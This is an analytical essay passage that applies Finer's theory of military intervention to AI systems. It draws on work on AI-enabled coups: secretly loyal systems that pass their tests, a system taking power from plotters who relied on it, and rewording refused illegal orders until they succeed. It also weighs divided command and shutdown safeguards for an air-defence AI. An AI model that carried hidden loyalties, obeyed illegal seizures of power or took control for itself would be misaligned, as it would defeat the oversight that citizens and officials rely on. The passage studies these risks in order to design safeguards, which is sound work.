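Finer thought the military had the greatest opportunity to intervene when the public admired it and the government depended on it but had lost the public's respect. Rosa Brooks reports that 61 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military in 2024, far more than in Congress, the presidency or the courts. That figure doesn't show how people would regard the military's AI systems. They might extend their trust in soldiers to the systems soldiers use, or they might trust soldiers precisely because they are people.

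A machine could, however, have one of the army's old advantages, which is that it appears to stand above party politics, although 62 per cent of Americans in a 2022 survey thought military leaders were becoming more politicised. An AI system has no party membership, and governments may vouch for its neutrality. Federal buyers must now require language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The White House rule exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. Finer noted that rules keeping soldiers out of political parties made their claim to speak for the nation more convincing, and an official certificate of neutrality might do the same for a machine.

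Soldiers usually lose their popularity once they govern. An AI system that ran services behind elected ministers might stay popular longer, because the ministers would still take the blame for prices and corruption. That popularity would make a minister reluctant to switch the system off, just as Hindenburg's made the Emperor reluctant to lose him, though it would not give the system any ambition.

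### Administration and the title to rule

Finer thought armies were held back by their inability to administer a complex society and by their lack of a moral title to govern. A capable AI system might overcome the first weakness. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI administrators because these systems could analyse vast amounts of data continuously, implement new regulations almost at once and apply policies more consistently than human officials. A junta with such a system would need fewer civilian experts, so their refusal to cooperate would matter less.

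Some of the difficulty would remain however capable the system was. Allied officers in occupied Germany chose mayors badly partly because they and the Germans could disagree about what made a mayor suitable, and more computing power does not settle a disagreement about what people want from their government.

Greater ability would not give the system a right to rule, either. Rousseau's argument applies with little change, since if strength gave a right to rule, a stronger system or a better-armed general would have an equally good claim. Finer's argument that ruling by force takes too much effort is less secure. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-powered security service might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. A government that could watch everyone with little effort would have less need for citizens who obeyed out of duty.

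An AI system might also govern while somebody else holds the title. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what existing law means. People would still vote and ministers would still sign laws, but they would be sovereign only in name. Germany's "silent dictatorship" was similar, but its generals got their way by threatening to resign, whereas an AI system would need no threat and perhaps no motive.

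### People who act through an AI system

The opportunity belongs to the AI system only if the system acts for itself. It may instead belong to a president, a general or a company executive who controls the system, and then that person's motive is the one that matters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus mainly on this case. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

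"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could make it easier to seize power. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly obey only them. Developers might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system passed its tests and served the army until the person it really served gave an order. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other people's computers. These methods can be combined. In one scenario, the head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him, then has those systems build military systems that are secretly loyal to him and eventually surround the White House.

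Their most plausible route needs no conspiracy at the start. During a confrontation with a rival power, a government buys robots to replace soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots obey it.

Civil supremacy, the principle Finer relied on to restrain armies, gives no protection when the highest civilian authority tries to seize power, because a machine that always obeyed that authority would carry out the seizure. This would not be military intervention in Finer's sense, since the armed forces would not be imposing anything on the civilians in charge. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are lawful. The danger of a machine with a veto over its government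 then returns, although a system that could refuse only clearly illegal orders would have a much smaller veto than one that acted on its own view of the national interest.

The machine's motive also cannot always be separated from its user's. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might unknowingly rely on a system with aims of its own. The coup would succeed at first, but the system would then take power from them.

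### Losing soldiers' power to refuse

A government that wants to turn its army on the public has to find soldiers who will do it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this protects people. Soldiers may overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the groups they come from. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both protections, since drones have no relatives among the public.

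Obedient machines would solve the guardianship dilemma for a ruler, but the public would lose a protection. In October 2025, Madagascar's president fell in a coup after an army unit refused to act against protesters. With an obedient automated force that was large enough, he might have stayed in power. The soldiers' discretion protected the crowd, but it also gave the army its opportunity, and a colonel became president.

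Replacing many soldiers with one AI system can make it easier to secure the obedience a plot needs. Suppose that a plot needs five battalions and that each commander, deciding independently, is 70 per cent likely to obey. The chance that all five obey is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. If one AI system with the same 70 per cent tendency controls all five battalions, the chance is 70 per cent. Splitting control between two such systems that differ enough to decide independently would lower it to 49 per cent.

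Singh found that commanders watch one another, so they are more likely to move together than the calculation assumes. If developers made a single AI system only 5 per cent likely to obey an illegal order, the plot would also be less likely to succeed with that system than with five ordinary commanders. But the system's user could reword the order and try again. At least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed about 64 per cent of the time, unless someone noticed the earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to use AI to prepare justifications for this purpose.

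#### Objections

AI systems cannot yet do any of this, and Davidson and colleagues write that all three of their risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Military AI at that time only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping to the law. The American command for autonomous warfare is still a plan. But Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter need not control a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The Algiers revolt shows that keeping other forces out is hard, because de Gaulle still had soldiers who would ignore the rebels. Many officers, however, wait to see who is winning. In another scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, plotters hack the system most officers rely on for advice, and it tells them all that the coup already has wide support. This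 would exploit the problem of expectations that Singh identified, and would not require armed robots.

A second objection is that soldiers' refusal was never a dependable protection. Iraqi troops restored order for an unpopular regime in 1952, and German troops crushed the Spartakists in 1919. This is true, but rulers still have to allow for the possibility of refusal, which Iraq's prime minister failed to do when he ordered troops through Baghdad in 1958. A ruler who knew that his forces could not refuse would have less reason for caution.

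A determined leader could also remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede this, but they think many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. They also argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. It can, however, try to exclude the supplier. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in October 2026 the company was asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge.

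### Coercion without an army

Rosa Brooks doubts that civil-military relations, the field Finer helped to found, is still the right place to look for these dangers. The field assumes that the armed forces hold most of the means of mass coercion. She thinks this is no longer true, because cyberattacks, engineered viruses, disinformation and control of networks give states, companies and individuals other ways to compel people.

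Brooks's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Elon Musk led early in President Trump's second term. A small group of computer experts, given access by the president, took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and helped freeze or cancel billions of dollars in spending, in part after a review that used AI. Brooks writes that the administration largely eliminated internal opposition "without a shot fired". Meanwhile, civilian control of the military was firmer than ever, since the president was dismissing senior officers he considered disloyal.

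She is right that civilian control of soldiers does not guarantee democracy, and the danger from people who act through AI systems supports this point. Her claim that the military is no longer the primary coercive threat is harder to accept. She concedes that the effect of disinformation on elections is difficult to quantify, and a cyberattack can shut down a pipeline but cannot control a capital city. DOGE also had the president's authority, although opponents challenged its actions in court, so it served the government rather than displacing it.

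Finer's idea of dependence holds up better against her criticism than his idea of an army does. A government's ministers should know which services they cannot do without and who or what can withhold them, whether a general, a company or a machine. When an AI system provides the service, a general, a company and the system itself may all be able to withhold it.

### An air-defence system in peace and in war

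Suppose a country has given one AI system control of its air-defence batteries and of the trucks that bring them missiles, fuel and spare parts. One company supplies the system. The head of the air force can change its instructions, the defence minister can order it shut down, and crews at each battery can still fire by hand. A stray drone crosses the border every few weeks in peacetime, but in war the enemy sends 200 a night.

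| Question | In peace | In war | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can crews defend the country with the system off? | Yes | No | Manual fallback, practised at wartime scale |
| Can crews get missiles without it? | Yes, from local stocks | Only for two nights | Divided command, with supply under separate control |
| Would the public accept switching it off? | Few would notice | Many would blame the government | Outside authority to withdraw it |
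| Is there time to review new instructions? | Weeks | Hours | Divided command, with a second approval for major changes |
| Does it have a title to rule? | No | No | None needed while people can still remove it |

The system has hardly any opportunity in peacetime, and an assessor might reasonably approve it then. Four of the five answers change when the war begins, although the system is the same. A peacetime assessment therefore has to include the answers expected in war.

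With the system on, the batteries stop 95 per cent of a raid, so 10 of the 200 drones get through. With it off, the crews can fire at only 60 drones and stop 80 per cent of those, so 152 get through. Switching the system off for one night therefore leads to roughly 142 extra hits. If the minister suspects a hidden fault that would do as much harm as 1,000 hits, switching off is worthwhile only if the chance of the fault is greater than about 14 per cent.

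| Situation | Extra hits per night with the system off | Suspicion needed to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 at most | 0.1 per cent |
| War, crews can fire at 60 drones | 142 | 14.2 per cent |
| War, crews can fire at 150 drones | 70 | 7 per cent |
| War, crews can fire at all 200 drones | 30 | 3 per cent |

A minister who put the chance of a fault at 5 per cent would switch the system off in peacetime. In war he would leave it running unless his crews could handle the entire raid by hand. The figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the chance of a hidden fault so precisely, but they show that the minister can keep the choice to switch off only if the manual fallback works at the scale of a war. If investigators needed ten nights to find the fault, even the best-prepared crews would let through 300 extra drones, and the minister would have to put the chance of a fault at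 30 per cent before switching the system off. A full inquiry into the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have taken weeks or months. For a fault that takes so long to find, the country needs a second system from a different supplier to take over.

The fallback also fails if the crews run out of missiles. Local stocks last for months in peace but only two nights in war, and after that the crews depend on supply trucks that the system directs. Ministers could put supply under a different system and a different commander, but this would make the force slower and less efficient, and in a war officers would press to merge the two again.

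Divided command also limits what a person could do with the system. A general who controlled both halves could cut off loyal units' fuel without firing at anyone, and could also close the country's airspace. Nigerian jets helped Benin's government survive the attempted coup of December 2025, and plotters who held the air defences might have kept them out. Davidson and colleagues recommend that orders pass through several officers or require several senior officials' approval, possibly with a judicial veto. Officials could not do this for every incoming missile, but they could require a second approval for rarer decisions, such as new targets or any use of force inside the country.

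After a month of raids, the public may credit the system with saving its cities, and a minister who switched it off would take the blame for the next hit. Prince Max could get rid of Ludendorff in 1918 partly because the Reichstag parties supported him. An outside authority, such as a parliamentary committee or a court with the legal power to withdraw the system, could give a minister similar support, or could act if the minister was the one misusing the system. The authority would need its own technical staff, because it could not judge the system if its only information came from the operators or the system itself.

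The government should also not be able to waive the authority's decisions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security recently revised its policy so that its chief AI officer may waive any of its internal AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, if the law and government-wide rules permit, but must record the reasons. Such waivers may be useful in an office, but in a war the people deciding whether to grant a waiver would be the ones who most want it.

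If an outside authority can withdraw the AI systems, an enemy could bribe, threaten or deceive its members into disarming the country in the middle of a raid. Requiring two bodies to agree would make this harder, but it would also slow a justified withdrawal. Neither body could safely use its power unless crews or a second system were able to take over.
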